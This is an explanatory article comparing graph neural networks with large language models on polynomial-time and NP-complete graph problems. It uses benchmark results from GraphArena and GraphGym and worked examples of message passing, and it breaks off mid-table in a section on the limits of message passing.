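# Graph neural networks and large language models on polynomial-time and NP-complete graph problems, and whether either generalises to larger graphs

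## Graph problems, and how the two kinds of model read a graph

A graph is a set of objects and a record of which pairs of them are linked. Road maps, friendship networks and molecules can all be represented as graphs, and many practical questions about them are graph problems, such as finding the shortest route between two places or the largest group of people who all know one another. Computer scientists have written algorithms for such problems for decades, and more recently researchers have tried neural networks, mainly of two kinds. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each object, and updates that vector from the vectors of the linked objects. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes text, so someone has to write the graph out in words or symbols first.

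Two benchmarks test both kinds of model on the same problems. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models and three GNNs on ten tasks, and both kinds of model lost accuracy on the larger graphs. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraphGym, a collection of 202 tasks on graphs of 10 to 10,000 objects, and trained GNNs on 70 of the tasks. Whether either kind of model generalises to graphs larger than those it learned from is a harder question that needs some terms defined first.

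### Nodes, edges and paths

A graph consists of objects, called nodes, and links between them, called edges. For example, a graph might have five nodes, A to E, and five edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E. The first three edges form a triangle, and the last two form a path from C through D to E.

Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is its number of neighbours. C has degree 3, E has degree 1, and the other three nodes have degree 2. A path is a route along edges from one node to another. The shortest path from A to E is A–C–D–E, which has three edges, so the distance between A and E is 3.

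In some graphs, each edge also has a number, called its weight, such as the distance in kilometres between two airports. A graph with N nodes can have at most N(N−1)/2 edges, so a graph with five nodes can have at most ten. A graph with only a few edges per node is sparse, one with a large share of the possible edges is dense, and one with all of them is complete.

### Polynomial time, NP and NP-completeness

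An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. One such algorithm is breadth-first search, the standard way to find a shortest path when edges have no weights. Starting from A in the example, it marks B and C as one edge away, D as two and E as three. It visits each node once and looks along each edge at most twice, so the work grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

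A clique is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair, and the largest one in the example is A, B and C. The obvious way to find the largest clique is to check every subset of the nodes. Five nodes have 32 subsets, 30 nodes have about a billion, and each added node doubles the number. Better algorithms skip most of that search, but nobody has found one that runs in polynomial time on every graph.

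The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this graph have a clique of at least three nodes?" is in NP because, given the nodes A, B and C, an algorithm can look up whether the three edges between them exist. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems have the same translation property but need not be in NP.

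Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is the P versus NP question, which remains open as of December 2026. The label "NP-complete" alone therefore does not fix how fast the best possible algorithm is. The label also describes how running time grows with the size of the graph, so it is a poor guide to how hard any single small graph is, since an ordinary computer can check a billion subsets.

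Strictly, "find the largest clique" is NP-hard, and only its yes/no version is NP-complete. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of problem in its benchmark, GT Bench, while GraphArena calls both NP-complete. The distinction matters little here, because for these tasks a polynomial-time algorithm for either version would yield one for the other.

It does matter how hard an answer is to check. Confirming that a proposed set is a clique is quick, but confirming that no larger clique exists requires another search. Tang and colleagues therefore call an answer feasible if it obeys the problem's rules, and count it towards accuracy only if it is also the best possible. In the example, {A, B} is a feasible clique but not the largest, and {A, B, D} is not a clique. They find the best answer with exact algorithms, which can take hours on some of the NP-complete tasks even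 though no GraphArena graph has more than 50 nodes.

These are the ten tasks, with the sizes of the "small" and "large" graphs for each:

| Task | What the answer must be | Graphs, and node counts (small; large) | Standard polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | Every node that neighbours both of two given nodes | Co-authors; 4–19; 20–50 | Compare the two neighbour lists |
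| Shortest distance | A path with the fewest edges between two given nodes | Linked encyclopaedia entries; 4–19; 20–50 | Breadth-first search from one of them |
| Connected components | One node from each separate piece of the graph | Social networks; 4–14; 15–30 | Breadth-first search, restarted until no node remains unvisited |
| Diameter | A shortest path between the two nodes that lie furthest apart | Linked encyclopaedia entries; 4–14; 15–30 | Breadth-first search from every node |
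| Maximum clique | The largest set with an edge between every pair | Co-authors; 4–14; 15–30 | None known |
| Maximum independent set | The largest set with no edge between any pair | Social networks; 4–14; 15–30 | None known |
| Minimum vertex cover | The smallest set that touches every edge | Social networks; 4–14; 15–30 | None known |
| Maximum common subgraph | The largest structure that two graphs share | Pairs of molecules; 4–9; 10–20 | None known |
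| Graph edit distance | The matching of two graphs' nodes that needs the fewest edits to turn one graph into the other | Pairs of molecules; 4–9; 10–20 | None known |
| Travelling salesman | The shortest round trip that visits every node once | Airports, weighted by distance; 4–9; 10–20 | None known |

In the five-node example, the diameter is 3, there is one connected component, and the only common neighbour of A and B is C. The largest independent sets have two nodes, such as A and E. The remaining nodes, B, C and D, form a smallest vertex cover. The nodes outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, so finding a smallest vertex cover is equivalent to finding a largest independent set.

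### How a graph neural network processes the example

A GNN starts with a vector for each node. If the nodes have properties, such as the type of atom in a molecule, the vector records them. If they have none, the degree can stand in. Each layer of the network then replaces every node's vector with a new one, in two steps. It combines the neighbours' vectors into one, and it merges the result with the node's own vector:

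$$a_v = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v' = \text{COMBINE}(h_v, a_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $h_v'$ is the new vector. One such round is called message passing, after the general framework in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), which covers at least eight earlier models. Training adjusts the numbers inside the two functions. The same functions apply at every node, so a GNN trained on ten-node graphs will run on a graph of ten thousand nodes without any change, though its output may not be good.

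The three GNNs in GraphArena differ mainly in how they aggregate. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the neighbours up:

$$h_v' = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that training can adjust or the designer can fix.

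GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, leaves the choice of aggregate open. The simplest is the mean:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W \cdot \big[\,h_v \,\|\, \text{mean}_{u \in N(v)}\, h_u\,\big]\Big)$$

The bars join the two vectors end to end, $W$ is a table of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The method then rescales each new vector to length 1. Hamilton and colleagues also tried an element-by-element maximum and a recurrent network that processes the neighbours in random order. To keep the amount of computation in training predictable, they drew a fixed-size random sample of each node's neighbours.

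The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, takes a weighted sum in which the weights depend on the vectors themselves:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\Big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

A small learned function computes the score $e_{ij}$ from the vectors of nodes $i$ and $j$, and the fraction turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In this model a node counts as one of its own neighbours.

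We can work through one round on the example by hand. Each node starts with its degree as a vector of length one, and we simplify the learned parts as far as possible. For GIN, we set $\epsilon$ to 0 and let the MLP return its input unchanged. For GraphSAGE, we stop at the pair of numbers inside the brackets. For GAT, we set $W$ to 1, drop $\sigma$, and use each neighbour's value as its score.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | GIN | GraphSAGE pair | GAT |
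|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 2 + (2 + 3) = 7 | (2, 2.5) | 2.58 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 2 + (2 + 3) = 7 | (2, 2.5) | 2.58 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 3 + (2 + 2 + 2) = 9 | (3, 2) | 2.48 |
| D | C, E | 2 | 2 + (3 + 1) = 6 | (2, 2) | 2.58 |
| E | D | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | (1, 2) | 1.73 |

For example, the GAT value for E comes from two scores, 1 for E itself and 2 for D. These become weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, which give 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 2 = 1.73.

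The GraphSAGE column shows that a mean loses the number of neighbours. C, D and E have three, two and one neighbours, yet the mean of the neighbours' values is 2 in all three cases, so only the node's own value, which is kept separately, distinguishes them. The sums are 6, 4 and 2. A maximum also loses repeats, since it cannot distinguish one neighbour with value 2 from three of them. The GIN paper therefore argues for the sum, though even with a sum, message passing gives identical results for certain graphs that differ. Researchers have since designed networks that can distinguish more graphs, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, reports that none has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

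After L rounds, a node's vector depends only on nodes at most L edges away. If E starts with 5 instead of 1 and GIN runs again, only D and E have different values from before after one round. C's value also differs after two rounds, and A's and B's after three. The GNNs that Wang and colleagues trained for GraphGym have 16 numbers per node and two rounds, so nothing three or more edges away affects a node's vector.

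Most of the benchmark questions are about the whole graph, so the network needs a readout step that merges all the node vectors into one, usually by adding or averaging them. A final learned layer then turns that vector into a prediction. GIN adds up the node values separately for each round and places the totals side by side. In the example, the starting values add up to 10 and the values after one round add up to 32, so the final layer would receive the pair (10, 32). If the task is maximum clique, training pushes the layer's output for this graph towards 3.

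The network outputs only the number 3, without identifying the three nodes that form the clique. Tang and colleagues set up their GNNs this way because producing full solutions would have required a special design for tasks such as edit distance. Their language models have to name the nodes. In one of their examples, the largest clique in the graph has four members, and Llama3-8b, a 2024 model, listed four authors who do not form a clique. A score based on the number alone would have marked that answer correct.

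Graph size also affects the readout. A sum over 1,000 nodes is usually far larger than any total the final layer received while training on 20-node graphs. A mean stays in the training range, but it does not encode the number of nodes.

### How a language model receives the same graph

The most common format for a language model is the edge list. In the GraphGym format, with A to E numbered 0 to 4, the example becomes:

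`Nodes: [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]`
`Edges: [[0, 1], [0, 2], [1, 2], [2, 3], [3, 4]]`

A description of the task comes before these lines, and the specific question and some instructions on how to answer come after. GraphArena uses names from the original data instead of numbers. Its clique prompts define the problem, show one solved example, and list the authors, then the pairs who have worked together.

A GNN's computation follows the graph's links, since the sum for node C includes only C's neighbours. In the text that a language model reads, the neighbours of node 2 are spread over three separate pairs, and the model has to collect them. This is trivial with five edges, but with 5,000 the pairs may be tens of thousands of characters apart.

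The text also gets longer with the graph, and Wang and colleagues worked out by how much. They counted in tokens, the word fragments and digit groups that language models process. The length of a prompt is a fixed part of 135 tokens, plus the node list, plus the edge list, and the edge list soon outweighs the rest:

| Nodes | Sparse (as many edges as nodes) | Dense (a quarter of all possible edges) | Complete |
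|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 225 | 231 | 435 |
| 100 | 1,035 | 7,863 | 30,134 |
| 1,000 | 9,135 | 752,344 | about 3 million |
| 10,000 | 117,113 | 97.5 million | 389.9 million |

On sparse graphs, the text describing the graph grows slightly faster than the number of nodes, because larger graphs need longer numbers as labels. On dense graphs, it grows with the square of the number of nodes. A language model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold a graph of 10,000 nodes with as many edges as nodes, one of 6,000 to 7,000 nodes with twice as many edges as nodes, or a complete graph of only about 200 nodes. A million-token window raises the limit for complete graphs to about 600 nodes. Edge weights add roughly 30% to the length of the text.

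A graph can also be written as an adjacency list, which gives each node followed by its neighbours ("2: 0, 1, 3"), or as an adjacency matrix, a grid of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each node. The matrix has N² entries however few edges there are. The choice of format changes how often language models answer correctly, even when the graph is the same. On GT Bench, Xu and colleagues gave eight models the same problems in four formats: ordinary sentences, structured language, adjacency lists and adjacency matrices. When the task was to decide whether a sparse graph is connected, accuracy ranged from 60.5% in the worst format to 89.1% in the best. Matrices did best on dense graphs, sentences on sparse ones and structured language on trees (connected graphs without loops). The effect was weaker, but still present, in the strongest reasoning models. *GraphOmni*, a benchmark presented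 at the ICLR conference in 2026, likewise found that the text format has a decisive effect on accuracy.

Tang and colleagues chose the edge list after a smaller test with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On the larger shortest-distance problems, the model scored 72.0% with an edge list, 77.4% with an adjacency list and 44.8% with a matrix. They judged the edge list the most stable of the three across tasks.

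GNNs avoid this problem when they combine neighbours with a sum, mean or maximum, because the result is the same in any order. Of the aggregates above, only the recurrent one in GraphSAGE depends on order. Language models also depend on it. One study that Xu and colleagues review found that shuffling the order of nodes and edges could take a model from strong performance to nearly random.

All of this applies to text mode, in which the language model works out the answer in words. In code mode, it writes a program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The prompt may then contain only the name of a file that holds the graph, so its length doesn't depend on the graph's size.

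### Three claims about larger graphs

People who say that a model "generalises to larger graphs" may mean different things, and evidence for one meaning can provide no support for another.

In the weakest sense, generalising to larger graphs means that accuracy holds up across a range of sizes the training data already covered. A GNN trained and tested on graphs of 4 to 50 nodes may do worse at 50 than at 10 because the larger problems are harder. Such a test shows how well the model learned that range, but not how it would do on graphs of 51 nodes. GraphArena's GNN results appear to be of this sort, since the training graphs came from the same procedure as the test graphs.

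Size generalisation, in the strict sense, means that a model trained on small graphs keeps its accuracy on larger ones. This would be useful for problems like maximum clique, where finding the correct answers to train on takes much more computation as graphs grow. Testing for it is simple with a GNN, because the experimenter decides which sizes go into training. It is harder with a language model, because nobody outside the developer knows which graphs, or what sizes of graph, were in its training text. A drop in accuracy between 20 nodes and 200 could therefore reflect unfamiliar sizes, longer prompts or more steps of work.

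The strongest claim is that the procedure is correct at every size. Breadth-first search has this property, and the evidence for it is a proof. Tests cannot establish it, because a model that is right on every graph up to 1,000 nodes may still fail at 10,000. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, give a version of the claim for neural networks, which only ever approximate an answer. Let $T(G)$ be the right answer for a graph $G$ and $F(G)$ the model's output, which in their setting is an average over random starting vectors. They require one fixed model with

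$$\sup_{G} |F(G) - T(G)| \le \varepsilon$$

This means the worst error over all graphs of any size stays below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$. The easier requirement allows a different model $F_N$ for each number of nodes N.

The difference between these two requirements is clear when a GNN must compute every node's distance from one marked end of a chain. A network with N−1 rounds can do this for a chain of N nodes, because information from the marked end has time to reach the other end. But no network with a fixed number of rounds works for every N, since on a long enough chain two neighbouring nodes far from both ends receive exactly the same information but have different distances. Nerem and colleagues prove a more general result. GNNs with random starting vectors can approximate any function of the graph at a fixed size, but for a broad class of these networks, including standard ones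 that use a mean or a maximum, there are functions that no single model can approximate at all sizes.

A model cannot learn the right procedure from examples if it cannot represent that procedure at every graph size. Even if it can, training may find different weights that fit the small graphs equally well but give wrong answers on large ones. A procedure that is correct at every size can also be slow. Searching every subset of vertices, for example, always finds a maximum clique but takes too long on large graphs.

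## Two direct comparisons and their results

GraphArena and GraphGym both compare GNNs with language models but rank them differently. In GraphArena, the best language model of 2024, working in text mode, beat three standard GNNs on everything except large NP-complete problems. In GraphGym, two years later, GNNs beat the average language model in text mode but lost to language models in code mode. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and graph sizes each paper includes in its averages.

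### How GraphArena builds and marks its problems

Tang and colleagues extracted their graphs from real data because random graphs can make a model look better than it is. When they gave GPT-4o random graphs of similar size, its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 98.6% on the smaller common-neighbour problems and from 62.6% to 73.0% on the larger ones.

The co-author graph covers about 1.35 million researchers and links any two who have worked together at least five times. The encyclopaedia graph has 1.16 million entries from Wikipedia, and the friendship graph combines four social networks with 6.1 million users. The flight network has only 3,390 airports. Tang and colleagues added an edge between every pair of airports without a direct flight, weighted by the shortest route between them, so that a round trip always exists. The 3.7 million molecules are already small graphs and did not need to be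 cut up.

To extract a problem of, for example, 12 nodes from a network of a million, a program takes a random walk. It starts at a random node, repeatedly steps to a random neighbour and occasionally jumps back to the start. The 12 nodes it visits most often, with the edges between them, become the problem. This favours tightly knit neighbourhoods, so the maximum clique problems, which average 13.2 nodes, have about half of all possible edges.

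Each task has 500 small and 500 large graphs, for 10,000 problems in total. The large graphs have 10 to 50 nodes, depending on the task, which is far smaller than the networks they come from. Some prompts still reach about 6,000 tokens because the text includes names and relations.

A script looks for a list of nodes in each response, checks whether the list obeys the rules of the problem, and compares it with the best answer. It grades a list that obeys the rules as correct if it is the best possible and suboptimal if it is not. It grades a list that breaks the rules as hallucinatory, and a response with no readable list as missing.

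Tang and colleagues ran each of the ten language models once, with the randomness of the output set low, so they could not measure how much a model's scores vary between runs. But each polynomial-time score is based on 2,000 problems and each NP-complete score on 3,000, so the choice of problems should shift a score by only about two percentage points either way. Most of the gaps discussed below are much larger.

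### The ten language models

All ten models were available by late 2024. This is the percentage of problems for which each gave the best possible answer:

| Model | Polynomial-time, small | Polynomial-time, large | NP-complete, small | NP-complete, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 58.7 | 47.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 6.3 |
| GLM-4-plus | 72.7 | 45.7 | 41.3 | 4.8 |
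| GPT-4o-mini | 68.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama3-70b | 61.2 | 31.6 | 36.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 59.0 | 39.9 | 20.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 51.4 | 24.7 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
| Mixtral | 37.8 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama3-8b | 28.5 | 9.4 | 20.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-7b | 25.2 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 0.9 |

Every model is less accurate on larger graphs and on NP-complete tasks, and none reaches 10% on NP-complete tasks with larger graphs. Larger models do better. Llama3-70b is more than twice as accurate as Llama3-8b on small polynomial-time problems and more than three times as accurate on large ones. The relative gap is smaller on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, where Llama3-70b scores 93.0% and Llama3-8b scores 79.6%.

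Models can score low for different reasons. On the large NP-complete problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best answer 7.2% of the time, a valid but inferior one about 45% of the time, and one that broke the rules 47% of the time. Qwen2.5-72b scored 0.7%, partly because more than a third of its responses count as missing, compared with about 6% or less for each of the other nine models.

### The GNNs against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

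Tang and colleagues then generated training problems with the same procedure as the test problems and trained GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE on them. They described the comparison as preliminary and limited their conclusion to GNNs without a design specific to the task. These are the results, with the share of its small-graph accuracy that each model keeps on large graphs:

| Model | Polynomial-time, small / large | Share kept | NP-complete, small / large | Share kept |
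|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 59.9 / 39.6 | 66% | 33.8 / 25.8 | 76% |
| GAT | 42.3 / 22.5 | 53% | 32.3 / 17.9 | 55% |
| GraphSAGE | 41.0 / 22.6 | 55% | 33.7 / 17.6 | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 / 58.7 | 71% | 47.8 / 7.2 | 15% |

On polynomial-time problems, Claude is about 20 points ahead of the best GNN on both small and large graphs, and it keeps a slightly larger share of its accuracy as the graphs grow. On NP-complete problems with small graphs, it leads by 14 points. But on NP-complete problems with large graphs, GIN is more than three times as accurate as Claude, and GAT and GraphSAGE are more than twice as accurate.

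The reversal does not show that the GNNs found better cliques or shorter routes than Claude, because they output only a number, while Claude had to name the nodes. The next section covers how much of the reversal this difference can explain. GIN also kept 76% of an accuracy of only 33.8%, and it is easier to keep a large share of a low score.

GIN clearly outperforms the other two GNNs on the polynomial-time tasks, but all three score about the same on the small NP-complete ones. Several of these tasks depend on the number of neighbours, which GIN's sum preserves but an average loses, so GIN's lead is expected. Tang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They report GNN accuracy only as an average over each group of tasks, so GIN's 25.8% could come from moderate scores on all six NP-complete tasks or high scores on two or three.

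The comparison is also uneven because the GNNs trained on thousands of similar problems, while Claude saw one solved example in its prompt. Tang and colleagues ran another experiment that gives some idea of how much this matters. They trained Qwen2-7b, a small language model, on 10,000 additional GraphArena problems with their correct solutions. Its accuracy on small polynomial-time problems rose from 20.4% to 84.3%, well above any GNN, and on large ones it reached 42.0%, about level with GIN. It also beat the GNNs on small NP-complete problems, with 39.5%, but reached only 6.2% on large ones. So 10,000 training examples were not enough to remove the reversal for this model.

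### GraphToken, a model that combines the two

If GNNs do better on one group of problems and language models on the others, combining them might give the strengths of both. GraphToken, a 2024 design by Bryan Perozzi and colleagues, uses a GNN to encode the graph as vectors, which the language model receives in place of a written description of the edges.

Tang and colleagues built a GraphToken model from GIN and Gemma-7b, trained it on a dataset comparable to the one used for the GNNs, and also tested GIN and Gemma-7b separately. The combined model generally scored better than Gemma-7b alone and worse than GIN alone. It beat both only on the large common-neighbour problems.

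This tests only one combination, with the weakest of the ten language models, so it is limited evidence about hybrids in general. It does show that a language model can fail to use information its GNN has already extracted, since GIN did better with a simple output layer than with Gemma-7b. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, also object that GraphToken needs a separately trained GNN for each task, and that its performance drops sharply when a GNN trained for one task is used for another. Such a hybrid therefore loses much of the convenience of a language model, which can take on a new problem from a description.

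### Later language models on the same problems

The paper by Hu and colleagues also includes a table of later text-mode scores on GraphArena. Llama-GT is the most accurate, followed by DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released in December 2024.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made Llama-GT in *GraphThought* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, on 30,000 examples of GraphArena's own ten tasks. Hu and colleagues' scores for Llama-GT and DeepSeek-V3 are identical to those in the GraphThought paper from seven months earlier, so the two papers count as one measurement of these models.

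Most of the work in GraphThought went into the training text, which contains reasoning as well as answers. For easier tasks, such as connected components, a program runs a classical method and writes out each step. For harder tasks there may be no simple method that reaches the best answer, so the program starts with a solution and writes steps that lead to it. For the largest independent set in the five-node example, a conventional solver returns {A, E}. The program then writes that it adds A and removes its neighbours B and C, leaving D and E, then adds E and removes D, leaving no nodes.

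Because the solver already had the answer, the text shows a correct sequence of choices but not why A is a good place to start. The language model has to learn from many examples which nodes tend to be in the answer.

These are the scores for small and large graphs, with edit distance from the GraphThought paper, because Hu and colleagues leave it out:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-GT |
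|---|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 88.4 / 77.6 | 100.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 98.8 |
| Shortest distance | 71.2 / 42.6 | 98.8 / 94.2 | 100.0 / 98.4 |
| Connected components | 82.6 / 24.6 | 100.0 / 93.2 | 99.6 / 83.6 |
| Diameter | 33.4 / 1.6 | 85.0 / 44.8 | 95.4 / 60.0 |
| **Polynomial-time average** | 68.9 / 36.6 | 96.0 / 82.9 | 98.8 / 85.2 |
| Maximum clique | 53.2 / 6.4 | 75.4 / 29.0 | 95.2 / 63.4 |
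| Maximum independent set | 42.8 / 1.4 | 64.2 / 30.4 | 99.4 / 90.0 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 29.4 / 7.4 | 36.6 / 12.0 | 97.2 / 74.4 |
| Maximum common subgraph | 48.6 / 1.2 | 54.4 / 1.2 | 49.6 / 3.6 |
| Graph edit distance | not given | 30.8 / 2.0 | 46.0 / 0.8 |
| Travelling salesman | 31.8 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 2.0 | 39.2 / 3.6 |
| **NP-complete average** | 39.2 / 3.3 | 49.7 / 12.8 | 71.1 / 39.3 |

With no special training and only a few worked examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3 does almost as well on large graphs as on small ones in three of the four polynomial-time tasks, and its average of 82.9% on large graphs is far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58.7%. On large NP-complete problems it improves to 12.8%, still below all three of GraphArena's GNNs.

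DeepSeek-V3 found the largest independent set on 64.2% of small graphs but the smallest vertex cover on only 36.6%, even though the two problems are equivalent and both tasks use graphs of the same sizes from the same social networks. The model apparently did not use this equivalence, or did not use it reliably.

Llama-GT is the first text-mode model here to beat GIN on large NP-complete problems, averaging 39.3% against 25.8%. It does well on the three tasks that ask for a set of nodes in a single graph, but almost always fails on large common-subgraph, edit-distance and travelling-salesman problems. Hu and colleagues' table lists its average across all tasks on large graphs as 64.0%, but that figure leaves out edit distance. Including edit distance lowers the average to 57.7%.

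The reasoning text accounts for part of the gain. Huang and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the answers alone. That copy scored 57.8% on large polynomial-time problems, against 85.2% with the reasoning. On large NP-complete problems it scored 29.8%, still slightly ahead of GIN. In an earlier experiment, Qwen2-7b reached only 6.2% after answer-only training on a third as many examples. The two experiments also used different base models and ways of writing the graph down, so the number of examples may not fully explain the gap.

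Huang and colleagues also compared Llama-GT with o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, on 50 problems per task. Llama-GT was about as good or better on the polynomial-time tasks and on vertex cover and independent set, while o1-mini was better at the travelling salesman problem. Fifty problems per task are too few to establish whether small differences are real.

The GNNs were not rerun in either paper. The GNN scores in GraphArena are for plain, general-purpose designs, while Llama-GT had three times as many training examples as Qwen2-7b and training text written for each task. A GNN developed with comparable effort might also do much better. The results show only that the GNNs outperformed the language models of 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 on large NP-complete problems, and that a small language model trained specifically for these tasks has since outperformed those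 GNNs.

### GraphGym's larger graphs and combined tasks

Wang and colleagues built GraphGym partly because existing benchmarks had few graphs of 1,000 nodes or more. GraphGym's graphs have 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 nodes, while GraphArena's largest have 50.

The 202 tasks are built from 100 basic problems. Forty are classical, such as shortest path, and sixty come from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. About a quarter of the tasks are single problems, and the rest combine two to four. One combined task, for example, is to determine whether a path joins two nodes and whether the nodes can be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Combining problems makes the tasks harder. In text mode, average accuracy was 39.6% on single problems and 25.1% on combinations of four.

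A language model wrote most of the benchmark, including the task descriptions, the programs that generate the graphs and the programs that compute the correct answers. About 20% of the answer programs initially contained errors. People tested them and sent the faulty ones back until they passed, so the final answers should be much more reliable than those from the first drafts.

For the comparison with GNNs, Wang and colleagues kept the 70 tasks whose answer is a single value. They followed GraphArena's approach and trained a separate network for each task on generated data. Besides GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE, they included the graph convolutional network (GCN), another standard GNN, which adds up neighbours' vectors with weights that depend on the nodes' degrees. The score is exact match, the percentage of answers that are entirely right, which is the same as accuracy:

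| Group | Average exact match on the 70 tasks |
|---|---|
| Language models in code mode | 61.1 |
| GNNs | 45.5 |
| Language models in text mode | 39.3 |

This comparison is cleaner than GraphArena's in that all the models faced the same 70 tasks and gave a single value as the answer, so neither side had the harder job of naming nodes. It is also narrower. It covers about a third of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because a standard GNN can answer them without extra design work.

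The GNNs were also small. They used only two rounds of message passing, so on tasks such as finding the distance between far-apart nodes, they could do little more than guess from local clues. Their score of 45.5% is weak evidence of what a deeper GNN, or one designed for the task, could do.

The averages also combine graphs of very different sizes, so they do not show whether a GNN trained on small graphs stays accurate on larger ones. A network could average 45.5% with the same accuracy at every size, or with high accuracy on 10-node graphs and almost none on 10,000-node graphs.

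### Why the two rankings differ

GraphArena's main comparison is between the GNNs and the best of ten language models, whereas GraphGym's text-mode figure is an average over a selection of models, some of them weak. The effect of this difference is easy to check because GraphArena's tables contain enough information to average its results in the same way.

| Average over all ten GraphArena tasks and both sizes | Accuracy |
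|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.7% |
| GIN | 37.8% |
| All three GNNs | 31.3% |
| All ten language models | 28.0% |

With every task weighted equally, the ten language models together perform slightly worse than the three GNNs, which matches GraphGym's ranking. Claude alone performs better than GIN, which matches GraphArena's. Neither ranking is wrong, but the results depend so much on the choice of language model that saying either group beats the other is a poor summary.

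The choice of language model matters in GraphGym too. Over all 202 tasks, exact match in text mode ranged from 6.2% for Llama-3.1-8B to 48.9% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The best text-mode models might well beat the GNNs' average of 45.5% on the 70 shared tasks, but the 48.9% can't be compared directly with that average because it covers a different and probably harder set of tasks.

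Graph size has the same effect. Half of GraphGym's sizes are at least 20 times larger than anything in GraphArena, and text-mode accuracy over the full benchmark fell from 66.7% at 10 nodes to 10.4% at 10,000. An average over four sizes therefore depends heavily on graphs that a language model can barely read or cannot fit into its context window. Text mode would have scored much higher if Wang and colleagues had stopped at 50 nodes.

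Two other differences should have helped the language models in GraphGym. They did not have to name the nodes behind an answer, and programs generated the graphs. Such graphs were easier for GPT-4o than real ones. Text mode still did worse than the GNNs, so graph size, the choice of models and the harder combined tasks must have outweighed both advantages.

Neither study includes the strongest language models of late 2026. GraphArena's scores have already become outdated once, when DeepSeek-V3 was 24 points more accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on large polynomial-time problems, and GraphGym's text-mode average may also become outdated. Graph size is a more persistent limit, because describing a large, dense graph takes an enormous amount of text, whichever model reads it.

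## The view that language models solve the problem while graph neural networks fit patterns

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the GNNs on most of GraphArena, but GIN was more than three times as accurate on the large NP-complete problems. In the February 2025 revision of their paper, Tang and colleagues suggest that GNNs "might be performing pattern-based regression rather than genuinely solving graph problems". Regression here means predicting a number from general properties of the input. On this view, a GNN outputs 4 as the size of the largest clique without finding the four nodes, because graphs with a similar number of edges usually have a largest clique of 4. Tang and colleagues write that language models appear closer to true problem-solving.

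One argument for this view is that a language model in GraphArena has to list the nodes in its answer, which is hard to do correctly by luck. In a ten-node graph whose largest clique has four members, there are 210 ways to choose four nodes. If only one of them is a clique, a random list of four nodes has a 1 in 210 chance of being correct, while a random guess at the size is correct far more often. Claude gave correct lists for 47.8% of the small NP-complete problems, with no training on those tasks beyond whatever its general training contained.

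The rest of their case is theoretical. Mathematicians have proved limits on what message passing can compute, and Tang and colleagues point out that standard GNNs "cannot even count triangles". A triangle is a clique of three, so a network that cannot detect triangles cannot always find the size of the largest clique. When it does output the right size, it must sometimes be relying on a property that is only correlated with that size.

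### Two graphs that message passing cannot distinguish

A small example proves the limit. A ring of six nodes has six edges, and so does a graph made of two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours.

Suppose that every node starts with the same vector, as happens when the nodes have no properties of their own and their degree is used instead. In the first round, each node combines its own vector with two identical neighbour vectors. Because every node applies the same function to the same inputs, all twelve still share one vector afterwards, and the same happens in every later round. The readout step then merges six copies of that vector for the ring and six for the triangles.

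| | Six-node ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
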